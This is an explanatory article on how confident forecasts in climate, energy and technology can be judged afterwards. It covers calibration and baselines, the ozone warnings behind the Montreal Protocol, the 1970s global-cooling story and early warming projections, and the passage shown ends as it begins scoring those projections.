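# Confident forecasts about climate, energy and technology: how often they came true, and why

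## How a forecast can be judged after the fact

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, ideally with a date and a degree of confidence. Forecasts are common in climate, energy and technology because decisions in these fields have long-lasting effects. A power station runs for decades, and a young doctor who chooses a specialty today will practise it for most of a lifetime. A few of these forecasts became famous. In the 1970s some scientists and journalists suggested that the Earth might be about to cool. Geologists gave dates for the peak of world oil production. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that AI would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. People still cite all three, mostly as cautionary tales and often without the original wording. Whether the forecasters deserve this depends on how their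 forecasts are judged, and judging a forecast is difficult even after its date has passed.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Many published numbers about the future are projections or scenarios rather than forecasts. A projection is a calculation of what would happen under stated assumptions, such as how much the temperature would rise if carbon dioxide emissions followed a given path. A scenario is one of several futures that an author describes without claiming it is the most likely. An oil company might describe a world of cheap oil and a world of strict climate laws and plan for both. If one of them never happened, that would not mean the planners had made a mistake.

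The difference between a projection and a forecast matters when deciding what caused a miss. If emissions turn out lower than a modeller assumed, the projected temperature will be too high even if the model's physics is right, so a fair test of the model has to use the real emissions. Newspapers tend to blur the difference by printing the middle number of a projection as if it were a forecast. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser had to deal with this problem when he chose old documents for a scoring study. He writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, that he accepted only authors who meant to tell readers which events were more likely, not those who merely set out to "paint possible futures".

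A proper forecast gives an event, a date and a level of confidence, and often a size, and any of these can be wrong on its own. In 1978 someone forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the direction was right and the size was wrong by about three points. The scorers in the study that Open Philanthropy had commissioned instead took the forecast to mean that the share would first reach about 55% around 1990. They marked it wrong because the share had reached that level in 1985. More oddly, they recorded an error of 13 years for a 1975 forecast of which antennas three deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985, because the stations had already had those antennas in 1972.

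### Resolving a forecast

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a stated test, whether it came true. This is easy for some old forecasts. In 1972 one forecaster wrote that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which keeps the longest continuous record, measured about 370 in 2000. Strictly, the forecast failed. But the concentration in 1972 was about 327, so roughly four-fifths of the expected rise took place, and readers would not learn this if the forecast were only marked false.

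One forecast from 1964 was that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." Its author didn't specify what accuracy score would count as reliable. A farmer who wanted to know about tomorrow's rain and an event planner who needed to know about next week's could honestly disagree about whether it came true. Another forecast from that year was for a central store of information with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

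Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A forecaster in 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Scorers later found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. One workaround for vague questions is to name the judges in advance. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users once estimated the chance that an unorthodox nuclear technology would prove itself before 2019. The question named two people to settle the matter and three physicists to break a tie. Users were then partly forecasting the judges' opinion, but the question would get an answer.

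Vague wording and missing records are two of the seven obstacles that, in Muehlhauser's account, kept him from learning much from old long-range forecasts, by which he means those that look ten or more years ahead. He lists five others:

- Forecasters seldom put a number on their confidence.
- Scorers usually have no simple rival method to compare the forecasts with.
- Forecasters had little reason to strive for accuracy. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them.
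- Very few studies can show which factor made some forecasts better than others, because their designers did not set them up as experiments.
- Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts that people need today, in the kind of question and in the training of the forecasters.

### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and the results. Of all the events given a 90% chance, about 90% should happen. If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, any one miss is excusable, because 90% allows for one failure in ten. But if the chances were really 90% and the events were independent, five or more misses would occur only about once in 600 tries. Five misses would be the expected result for a forecaster who had given each event a 50% chance.

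Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent many years collecting forecasts from political experts, scored calibration by, in effect, squaring the gap between the stated chance and the actual frequency. On his scale, which Open Philanthropy reproduces, an average gap of ten percentage points scores 0.01 and a gap of twenty points scores 0.04. The forecaster above, who was off by forty points, would score 0.16.

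Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many independent forecasts, each with a numerical probability. Ten forecasts that all depend on the price of oil amount to little more than one, and a single forecast cannot show calibration. Someone who gave an 80% chance of success to a project that famously failed may have judged the odds about right. When forecasters express their confidence in words, readers have to guess what probability they meant. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later explained that he had meant odds of three to one against. Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who tell the story in a 2015 book, suspect that Kennedy found the phrase much more encouraging than that.

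Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but adds no new information. A high hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true, can be just as uninformative. A forecaster could reach 100% by making a hundred predictions as safe as Muehlhauser's example, that the world's population will be above five billion in ten years.

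A forecaster's score can be compared with a baseline, a simple rival method that answers the same questions. A scorer might extend the past trend in a straight line, poll educated laypeople at the time of the forecast, or guess at random. Tetlock gave his experts questions with fixed sets of answers, so he knew that random guessing would get a third of the three-way questions right. A score of 45% on those questions is respectable, but 90% is poor if "no change" would have been the right answer 95% of the time.

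A baseline can also show that a forecast that failed its test was still better than a simple extrapolation. Between 1962 and 1972 carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose from about 318 to 327 parts per million. Extending that trend in a straight line gives about 353 for 2000, when the true value was about 370. The forecast of 380 was closer, at only 10 too high. For most old long-range forecasts nobody can make even this rough comparison. Two large scoring studies used random guessing as their baseline, but Muehlhauser found it unconvincing in both.

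### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser noticed that both sides of the argument about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Writers who think it works list a few forecasts that look prescient in hindsight, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. Both lists can be accurate, but they don't show how often forecasts come true.

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when people pick forecasts to examine because they were striking or wrong. Suppose that forecasters make 1,000 forecasts and half come true. Journalists retell one in twenty of the failures, because failure makes a good story, but only one in a hundred of the successes. The public then hears of 25 failures and 5 successes, and concludes that forecasters are right one time in six when they were right half the time.

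Scorers can avoid most of this by choosing a set of documents first and then scoring everything in it, as the studies of large collections of forecasts do. Some selection remains. The study that Open Philanthropy commissioned favoured documents written with real effort for a demanding audience, such as an agency of a leading government, and the people who wrote them may well do better than the average pundit. Famous cases are still worth studying because each leaves a written record from which one can often work out how a particular method went wrong or right, but they cannot supply a success rate.

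### The ozone layer and the self-defeating forecast

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails because people believe it and prevent what it predicted. The standard example concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions that releases the chlorine again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. By 1979 scientists had projected that 15–18% of the ozone would be lost if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere.

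Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that restricts CFCs and similar chemicals, in September 1987. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) credits scientific assessments that had established the threat. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) points instead to the ozone hole, an unexpected springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. The two accounts are compatible, and they suggest that the early warnings correctly identified the chemicals responsible and the direction of change, but not where the worst damage would appear.

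The large global losses never happened. The warning would count as a miss if judged only by the outcome, so a fair verdict needs an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. Newman and colleagues made one with a computer model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds all affect one another. They assumed that production of the chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974, as if there had been no warning. This was a modest assumption, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year until then.

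In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, relative to 1980. Shortly before 2040, the global average drops below the level scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic hole. In the 2050s, the stratosphere over the tropics becomes cold enough for the same reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere collapses within about six years. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

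The earlier figures are more trustworthy than the later ones. Newman and colleagues concede that nobody can know how much CFC the world would have used, and it seems unlikely that governments would have let the ozone layer vanish for decades without acting. The figures for the 2050s and 2060s are therefore best read as an extreme case. The figure for 2020 requires much less extrapolation, and a simpler model with a different design gave similar losses from 2000 onwards.

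McKenzie and colleagues then compared calculations of this kind with measurements on the ground. They used Newman's model and a separate one from New Zealand, and the two agreed on the long-term course. In these calculations, the UV index, a measure of how strongly sunlight burns skin, would have risen by about 20% at mid-latitudes between the early 1990s and the late 2010s without the treaty. The index measured at clean-air sites around the world stayed roughly constant. The measurements can confirm only what happened with the treaty, so the 20% rise remains a calculation. They also start too late to cover the 1980s, when ozone records imply that ultraviolet levels were rising.

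The treaty is now the basis for a new projection. A 2022 assessment, cited by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projects that if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. One year's ozone hole can't show whether this projection is right. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole among the four or five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to unusual winds around Antarctica and still expects recovery later this century. Leaks from factories are a more serious threat to the projected dates. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material for other products, because its drafters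 assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that these emissions are now slowing the recovery.

A forecaster whose warning did not come true can claim that it led people to prevent the harm, but without good evidence for that claim, the forecast was probably just wrong. There is good evidence in the ozone case. Scientists identified the chemicals causing the damage, governments cut them and gave the warning as their reason, the chemicals declined, and models that reproduce the real atmosphere show heavy ozone losses without the cuts.

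### Questions for an old forecast

The same five questions apply to each famous forecast. What were the forecaster's original words and conditions? How confident was the forecaster? What method did the forecaster use, and would a simple baseline have done as well? What happened, judged by a test the forecaster could have accepted at the time? Why did the forecast succeed or fail? The reason may be a sound or faulty method, luck, an assumption that failed, or people hearing the warning and acting on it.

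## Global cooling in the 1970s: what was predicted, and by whom

People who doubt forecasts of global warming often say that scientists in the 1970s forecast the opposite. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that "all the climate scientists believed an ice age was coming", and the sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 1999 that orthodox opinion had once held the world to be cooling. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) collected these and similar statements and checked them against the journals of the time. It found a handful of papers that pointed to cooling and many more that pointed to warming. But the story did begin with a real cooling trend, which thermometers had recorded since the 1940s and which nobody could explain for years.

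### The measured cooling and the distant ice age

J. Murray Mitchell, a US government climatologist, published the first up-to-date estimate of global temperature in 1963. He averaged records from nearly 200 weather stations by band of latitude and found that temperatures had climbed fairly steadily from the 1880s until about 1940 and had fallen since. Mitchell had shown that large volcanic eruptions cool the hemisphere in which they happen, but there had been few since 1940, so volcanic dust did not seem to explain the cooling. In 1961 he had called it an "enigma". Spencer Weart recounts this history in *Aerosols* (2026), published by the American Institute of Physics.

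By the time Mitchell updated his figures in 1972, most climatologists accepted the cooling trend. George and Helena Kukla of Columbia University found in satellite data that snow and ice had suddenly spread over more of the Northern Hemisphere in 1971. Severe winters in Asia and North America and a long drought in Africa added to the worry, and people began to fear for the world's food supply.

The cooling turned out not to be worldwide. In 1976 Damon and Kunen examined the sparse records from the Southern Hemisphere and found temperatures rising there. The world average had fallen mainly because the Northern Hemisphere had cooled. The average had also stopped falling. In 1981 James Hansen and colleagues calculated that it had risen by 0.2°C between the mid-1960s and 1980. The best-known articles about a cooling world therefore appeared about a decade after the cooling had ended.

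Geologists, meanwhile, were revising the history of the ice ages. Textbooks described four short ice ages separated by long warm periods. New dating of corals, ice cores and sea-floor mud showed that the ice ages were long and the warm periods between them typically lasted barely 10,000 years. The new dates also fitted an old theory of the Serbian engineer Milutin Milankovitch, who had calculated how slow, regular changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit alter the sunlight that reaches each latitude. Because those changes are predictable, the next ice age became roughly predictable too. James Hays and colleagues wrote in 1976 that the climate was heading towards large northern ice sheets over the next several thousand years. They added that their forecast left out human effects such as the burning of fossil fuels, and that their method could not predict changes faster than cycles of about 20,000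 years.

The cooling was much too fast to be caused by the orbital changes that made an ice age due, though the two findings were easy to confuse. If an ice age lowers temperatures by seven degrees (a figure Newsweek printed in 1975) over 10,000 years, the orbit accounts for less than 0.02 degrees of cooling in 25 years. Mitchell had measured about half a degree in the north. Something else was causing that cooling, and it could stop at any time.

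### Reid Bryson's dust hypothesis

Reid Bryson, a meteorologist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that aerosols, the fine particles that farming and industry put into the air, were reflecting enough sunlight to account for the cooling Mitchell had reported. When he flew across India in 1962, there were no clouds, but smoke from burning fields and dust from overgrazed land hid the ground. He later saw similar haze over Brazil and Africa. At a symposium in Dallas in 1968, he showed a chart on which dust in the Caucasus rose along with Soviet economic output.

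Mitchell was on the same panel and disagreed. He calculated that a few recent volcanic eruptions explained about two-thirds of the northern cooling, and that humanity was playing "a very poor second fiddle to nature as a dust factory". But if emissions kept growing exponentially, he expected carbon dioxide to warm the world by about 1°C by 2000, after which cooling from aerosols would outweigh the warming and the planet would cool at an accelerating rate.

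Bryson grew more worried in the early 1970s. In 1974 he pointed out that people emitted most aerosols in the northern middle latitudes, where the cooling was also clearest. He calculated that a change of a few tenths of a degree in the temperature contrast between the equator and the pole could shift the winds that bring the monsoon to India and the Sahel. He took this argument to journalists and Congress, calling it "the human volcano".

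William Kellogg, another prominent meteorologist, raised two objections in 1975. Smoke is dark, so it absorbs sunlight as well as reflecting it, and might warm the air around it. Rain also washes aerosols out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Kellogg admitted that his calculation of the warming from smoke depended on properties that nobody had measured well, but his point about rain did not depend on that calculation. If emissions of both stay level, the amount of aerosol also stays level while carbon dioxide keeps accumulating, so the warming from carbon dioxide must eventually exceed any cooling from aerosols.

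### Rasool and Schneider's calculation

The most quoted paper in the cooling debate is *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols* (Rasool and Schneider, 1971). S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, who worked at NASA's Institute for Space Studies in New York, asked whether carbon dioxide or dust could set off a runaway change that left the Earth as hot as Venus or as cold as Mars. Schneider had trained as an engineer, and this was his first paper on the atmosphere.

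They modelled the whole planet as a single column of air. It had 60 layers, each half a kilometre thick, with temperature falling by 6.5°C per kilometre of height and cloud covering half the sky. In a steady climate, the planet radiates as much energy to space as it absorbs from sunlight. So they changed the amount of carbon dioxide or dust and calculated the surface temperature at which the two balanced again.

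Carbon dioxide had a small effect. Doubling it warmed the surface by 0.8°C, and an eightfold increase warmed it by less than 2°C. The gas absorbs heat mainly in one band of infrared wavelengths, and once that band is nearly opaque, each further addition makes less difference.

Dust was harder to model because small particles scatter and absorb both incoming sunlight and outgoing heat. For the particle sizes that Rasool and Schneider assumed, a dust layer's optical thickness was about nine times as great for sunlight as for heat. They also placed the dust in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, where the air is nearly as warm as the ground, so even a layer that blocked all the heat from below would radiate almost as much itself. Adding dust therefore cut the sunlight but barely changed the outgoing heat, and the surface cooled. This cooling sped up as dust accumulated, whereas the warming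 from carbon dioxide slowed as the gas accumulated.

The result depended on how much dust there would be. Measurements in remote places suggested that haze reduced direct sunlight by about a tenth. Some studies suggested that the amount of dust in the air had doubled in 60 years, and one projection was that humanity's potential to pollute would grow six- to eightfold in the next 50. Rasool and Schneider said it was difficult to predict how much haze would follow. They assumed a fourfold increase, which they thought "cannot be ruled out as a possibility within the next century". The model then gave a cooling of as much as 3.5°C, which they believed could set off an ice age if it lasted several years.

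This is a projection rather than a forecast, since it includes no probability for the fourfold increase. The paper's last sentence says the increase might not happen because nuclear power might largely have replaced fossil fuels by then. But the abstract ends with the ice age, and "trigger an ice age" has an exclamation mark in the opening paragraphs.

Two months later Schneider wrote to the New York Times to answer a mining editor who had called the greenhouse effect an idiocy. He said that carbon dioxide and dust pushed the climate in opposite directions and that scientists did not yet know which effect would be stronger. Gavin Schmidt (2011) reprints part of the letter in *Steve Schneider's first letter to the editor*. The director of Schneider's institute, surprised to see the letter in print, fired him by telephone, but NASA soon had him reinstated.

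### How the calculation came apart

Rasool and Schneider disclosed one of the largest errors in a note at the end. Their warming for doubled carbon dioxide was less than a third of the figure published in 1967 by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who built the leading climate models of the day. Rasool and Schneider listed three technical reasons, including weaker absorption by the gas, and argued that the levelling-off of the warming curve mattered more than its height. That is a fair defence if the question is whether the Earth could become like Venus, but it does not help in judging whether warming from carbon dioxide will outweigh cooling from dust, which is what most people have since used the paper for.

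In 1972 Robert Charlson and colleagues also objected to the assumption that nearly all the dust lies below the clouds, where it can dim only the cloudless part of the Earth. Rasool and Schneider conceded in *Response* (1972) that their conclusions depended critically on assumptions of this kind. The assumed fourfold increase was even less plausible, because pollution would have had to grow exponentially to levels that Weart, in the AIP history, calls "beyond anything possible". Schneider later described two further problems to Science News, for *Cooling climate 'consensus' of 1970s never was*. Dense haze covered only about a fifth of the planet, mostly around big cities, and methane, ozone and CFCs warmed the Earth as well as carbon dioxide.

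Schneider made many of the corrections. In *Volcanic Dust, Sunspots, and Temperature Trends*, Schneider and Mass (1975) based their estimate of the dust effect on the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali, after which instruments on Mauna Loa recorded a drop of nearly 2% in direct sunlight. Most of the scattered light still reaches the lower atmosphere, so they counted only a quarter of the drop, or 0.5%, as lost. They combined a historical index of volcanic dust with a disputed formula linking the sun's brightness to sunspots, and ran their model from 1600. It reproduced the cold of the late 1600s and the warming up to 1950. They then added carbon dioxide and extended the run to 1989.

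"Volcanic Dust, Sunspots, and Temperature Trends", a 1975 paper by Stephen Schneider and Clifford Mass, correctly forecast that carbon dioxide would dominate temperatures "soon after 1980". It also forecast a very strong dip in temperature between 1976 and 1981, which did not occur. The dip came from a sunspot formula that Schneider and Mass said plainly they were not endorsing. With so many adjustable numbers, they wrote, "one could fit almost anything to anything". Their forecast about carbon dioxide deserves some credit, but it rests on a simple model of the gas, and the rest of the paper did little to support it.

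In 1978, Hansen and colleagues ran a stronger test by simulating the Agung eruption in their own model, which reproduced both the size and the timing of the cooling that followed. Having checked the model against a known dose of aerosols, they used it to conclude that greenhouse gases had become the dominant influence. In *Discover*'s *Whatever Happened to Global Cooling?*, Schneider said he had been among those who talked about global cooling and had also shown what was wrong with the idea "within three years".

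### What the newspapers and magazines printed

By then the idea had reached a much larger public. TIME's *Another Ice Age?* (1974) opened with droughts, floods and cold winters around the world and suggested that they were parts of one "global climatic upheaval". Its evidence included thick pack ice near Iceland and armadillos moving south from the Midwest. According to the unsigned article, global temperature had fallen by about 2.7°F since the 1940s. A year later Peter Gwynne reported in Newsweek that Mitchell had found a drop of half a degree in the Northern Hemisphere between 1945 and 1968. TIME's figure was about three times as large if Gwynne meant Celsius, and about five times as large if he meant Fahrenheit.

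Gwynne's article, "The Cooling World", is the one people still quote, but its numbers are inconsistent. Bryson told him that an ice age was about seven degrees colder than the warmest eras and that the current cooling had already taken the planet a sixth of the way there. A sixth of seven is more than one degree, at least twice the drop that Mitchell had measured.

The article's boldest forecast was about food. Gwynne wrote that harvests might begin to drop within about ten years, and that meteorologists were "almost unanimous" that the cooling would reduce farm output for the rest of the century. He did not say who these meteorologists were or how he knew their views. He named several scientists, but Peterson and colleagues found that none of them had projected future temperatures. Three described past cooling, and one described how sensitive farming is to weather. A reader would still think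 that meteorologists had forecast decades of cooling.

Other articles had the same gap between headline and text. In 1973 Science Digest told readers to brace themselves for another ice age, then explained that it was between 200 and 2,000 years away. In *Climate Change* (Science News, 1975), John Douglas warned that the good climate of recent decades "may be degenerating". Further down he wrote that nobody understood the cooling well enough to extrapolate it, and that by 2000 there would be enough carbon dioxide in the air to warm the Earth by half a degree. The warming forecast was good, but hardly anyone remembers the article for it.

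Journalists did not agree among themselves either. In May 1975 the New York Times ran the headline "Scientists ask why world climate is changing; major cooling may be ahead". Three months later it ran a headline about a "warming trend" on another story by the same reporter, Walter Sullivan. In February 1976 Sullivan reported that two authorities on climate had called recent predictions of an impending ice age irresponsible. That report appears in *A stroll through the New York Times Archives*, a list that CEI, an advocacy group, compiled to show how often the newspaper had changed its position. The list does show that, but it also shows that climatologists objected to the ice-age stories while they were still appearing.

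In a 2014 column for Inside Science, *My 1975 'Cooling World' Story Doesn't Make Today's Climate Scientists Wrong*, Gwynne wrote that his article's hypotheses had "seemed right at the time" but that climate scientists now knew them to be "seriously incomplete". El-Hai (2017), who quotes these lines, calls the column a "humbling recantation", which is a little strong. Gwynne gave up the science but still maintained, correctly, that he had reported a real strand of climatological thinking. However, his article had presented that strand as nearly everyone's view.

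### The scientists who did forecast cooling

A few scientists did put their names to something that can be checked:

- In 1970 the ecologist Kenneth Watt said that if present trends continued, the world would be 11 degrees colder by 2000. Village's *Hot Air on Cold Air* (2017) revisits the forecast in an article on the cooling scare. It was not even a sound extension of the trend. Mitchell's half a degree in 23 years, carried forward in a straight line, gives about 0.7 degrees more cooling by 2000.
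- On 9 July 1971, the day the paper on aerosols came out, the Washington Post reported Rasool's view that a disastrous new ice age could be as little as 50 or 60 years away. Schmidt blames a journalist's desire for sensation and points to the "if" in the paper. The 50 years ran out in 2021, when the world was nearly 1°C warmer than in 1971.
- In September 1972 Hubert Lamb, who directed climate research at the University of East Anglia, gave the Associated Press an interview that appeared in Deseret News' *Ice Age Coming* (1972). He expected the rest of the century to grow colder and colder, and the full ice age to arrive in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet test the part about the ice age. The part about the century was wrong.
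- In 1976 Bryson and his colleague Gerald Dittberner calculated that aerosols would more than offset carbon dioxide, so that a slight fall in temperature was to be expected and had already begun. Another researcher challenged the calculation within a year, and the world warmed.

None of the four gave a probability, so we can't tell how surprised any of them should have been. Lamb and Bryson were serious climatologists, and Lamb had compiled the index of volcanic dust that Schneider and Mass used. Other scientists of similar standing forecast the opposite. In *Climatic change*, the geochemist Wallace Broecker (1975) correctly forecast that the cooling would give way to pronounced warming within a decade or so.

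### What the official reports said

The US National Academy of Sciences published *Understanding Climatic Change* in 1975, and people have quoted it ever since as evidence of alarm about cooling. Most of the report described what scientists did not know and proposed a plan for research. Its panel wrote that the basic scientific questions were largely unanswered and that "in many cases we do not yet know enough to pose the key questions". The panel thought the amount of particles in the atmosphere might rise by another 60% by 2000, but concluded that nobody could reliably determine their effect on global temperature. It saw some chance of a serious cooling within a hundred years. Gwynne quoted its warning that a major change of climate would force economic adjustments everywhere, but that warning applied to warming as well as cooling.

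Some later writers have shortened quotations from an official report so that it appears to forecast an ice age. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted the National Science Board's 1972 view that the present warm period "should be drawing to an end" and leading into the next glacial age. He left out the board's date for that ice age, some 20,000 years away, and the next sentence, where the board said it was possible or even likely that human interference had already put the climate on a different path. A US senator then repeated the shortened version on the Senate floor.

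The Central Intelligence Agency took cooling more seriously than either scientific body. In a working paper circulated in August 1974, its analysts treated a change to a colder climate as already under way and worried about what it would do to harvests and governments. They relied heavily on Bryson's group at Wisconsin, which thought the world was returning to the climate of the early nineteenth century, so the paper adds little independent evidence about what climatologists believed. Bryson also appears in the TIME and Newsweek articles and in a 1976 National Geographic feature, and he wrote the preface to Lowell Ponte's book *The Cooling* (1976). Ponte wrote that cooling could kill billions of people by 2050. Even Bryson warned in the preface that there were "very few pages" he could accept as a scientist without questions about accuracy, precision or balance.

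### Counting the papers

Anecdotes could not show what most scientists had thought, so Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck counted papers. They searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal Nature and JSTOR, a large library of scholarly journals, for papers published from 1965 to 1979. Their search terms included "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling". They also followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the subject, which made the search more complete but harder to repeat exactly. They left out conference proceedings but included a few prestigious reports.

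A paper qualified if it projected climate over decades to a century, or discussed an influence on climate that mattered over that span. Most gave no temperature for a specific year, but scientists generally agreed that both carbon dioxide and human aerosols were increasing. A paper that estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide therefore counted as a warming paper, and one that estimated the cooling from human aerosols counted as a cooling paper. Papers counted as neutral if they projected no change, discussed both influences without concluding which would dominate, or said that too little was known.

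| Group | Papers, 1965–1979 | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neutral | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

The cooling papers received 325 citations, 12% of the total. Rasool and Schneider's paper accounts for 144 of them, and some of those citations were made to point out its mistakes. Peterson told Science News that the result surprised his team, who had heard the story of the cooling consensus so often that they misremembered the period.

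Many of the 44 warming papers are studies of a single influence on climate, so not all of them are forecasts. About 30 of the 44 date from 1975 or later, while five of the seven cooling papers had appeared by the end of 1974. A reader of Fleck and Connolley's online summary of the survey pointed out that there were more cooling papers than warming ones in 1971. A student who followed the journals in 1972 could reasonably have thought the question was still open.

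A 1977 survey provides separate evidence that does not depend on how papers are classified. The National Defense University in Washington asked climatologists what they expected, and the 24 who replied tended to expect a slight warming. They did so even though the eastern United States had just had a severe winter, which might have tilted opinion towards cold.

### The recount

Kenneth Richard, who writes for the sceptical website NoTricksZone, rejected the survey. He listed 285 papers from the 1960s to the 1980s that he said showed a robust scientific consensus on global cooling. He mainly argued that the survey addressed the wrong question, because the scare was mostly about cooling that had been going on for decades and the harm it was already doing, and only partly about the future.

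Kirtley (2018) replied in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* that this changed the subject, because many of the 285 papers describe or try to explain the fall in temperature since the 1940s without predicting what would come next. Richard had also treated 1960 to 1989 as the 1970s, and he had not published his search terms. He added no new papers to the warming or neutral groups, which makes it hard to believe that he looked for any. He counted a quarter of the papers in the original survey as cooling papers, including some that the survey had classed as neutral or warming. His list also had numbering errors and included three papers twice.

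Richard is right that there was something like a consensus on global cooling, if the term means only the cooling that had already happened. Peterson and colleagues themselves write that scientists widely accepted that trend by the early 1970s. But people bring up the 1970s to argue that climatologists make bad forecasts, and only papers that made predictions are relevant to that argument. Kirtley's objection to the method would be serious on any subject. Without search terms or a rule for counting papers on the other side, a list of 285 papers shows that such papers exist but doesn't show what share of the literature they make up.

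### What failed

The hypothesis that aerosols would cool the planet was partly right. In the 1990s, with far better data and models, scientists concluded that industrial haze, helped by volcanoes, had held down northern temperatures in the mid-twentieth century. Bryson was right to suspect human pollution, although he and most others had overlooked the sulphate droplets from burning fuel that made up much of the haze. But he wrongly expected aerosols to keep outpacing carbon dioxide. Rasool and Schneider also erred toward cooling, because they overestimated dust and underestimated greenhouse warming.

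The cooling forecast hardly counts as self-defeating in the way the ozone forecast does. Industrial countries passed clean-air laws that helped to keep pollution from doubling and redoubling, but they did so mainly because smog made people ill, and the warming would have come anyway. If anything, cleaner air has let more of the greenhouse warming show.

The journalists were more at fault than the scientists. They reported on real scientists and real measurements, and several included the necessary qualifications somewhere in their articles. But they presented a cooling of half a degree, an ice age thousands of years away and a conditional calculation in a way that readers could mistake for one forecast. The clearest error was Gwynne's phrase "almost unanimous", because the scientists he named had not expressed such agreement.

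Scientists never reached a consensus that the climate would cool, so cooling was not a failed consensus forecast. They had no consensus on warming in the early 1970s either. In 1972, most specialists could have said something close to what Schneider told the New York Times, that two influences had opposite effects and nobody had measured them well enough. By July 1979, attention had shifted so far from cooling that a National Research Council report on carbon dioxide and climate, from a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, did not mention it. The scientists who expected warming had reached that view while the published temperature record still showed cooling, so a forecaster who extended the recent trend would have got the direction wrong.

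## Global warming projections published between 1970 and 2007

In the 1970s, several of the scientists who expected warming published figures for future temperatures, which can now be checked against about half a century of measurements. Nearly all of these figures were projections based on assumed emissions, so a projection can be wrong because of those assumptions as well as the physics. It can also be right because two mistakes cancelled out.

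### From Manabe to the IPCC

Syukuro Manabe published one of the earliest projections in 1970. Such a projection needs a future concentration of carbon dioxide and a climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows when the concentration doubles. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so the projected warming is the sensitivity multiplied by the number of doublings. Wallace Broecker used a sensitivity of 2.4°C in 1975, according to Carbon Brief's *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (2017). At that sensitivity, a rise from 330 to 370 parts per million, about a sixth of a doubling, gives 0.4°C of warming.

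In 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney estimated climate sensitivity at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The resulting range of 1.5–4.5°C was standard for decades. The estimate has no date attached, so it can't be checked against any single year's temperature, but it has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, kept the central estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C.

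The Charney panel also pointed out that the oceans would delay the warming because they take up heat slowly. James Hansen and colleagues at NASA included this delay in a 1981 projection. According to Carbon Brief, they assumed a sensitivity of 2.8°C and also tried values from 1.4°C to 5.6°C. In 1988 Hansen's group published the first projections over time from a general circulation model, which divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates the winds, heat and moisture in each. They ran it for three scenarios. Emissions grew fast in Scenario A and more slowly in Scenario B, while in Scenario C governments cut them drastically. Hansen's group called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". From 1990 onwards the best-known projections were in the IPCC's reports.

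### Two ways to score a projection

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) has 17 projections in its main count. The team decided what to include before scoring anything. A paper from before the early 1990s qualified if it gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. Eleven papers qualified, with 14 projections between them, and the other three are the main projections from the IPCC reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. The papers that qualified include poor ones, such as Rasool and Schneider (1971), as well as good ones. The team left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years of data were too few to test it.

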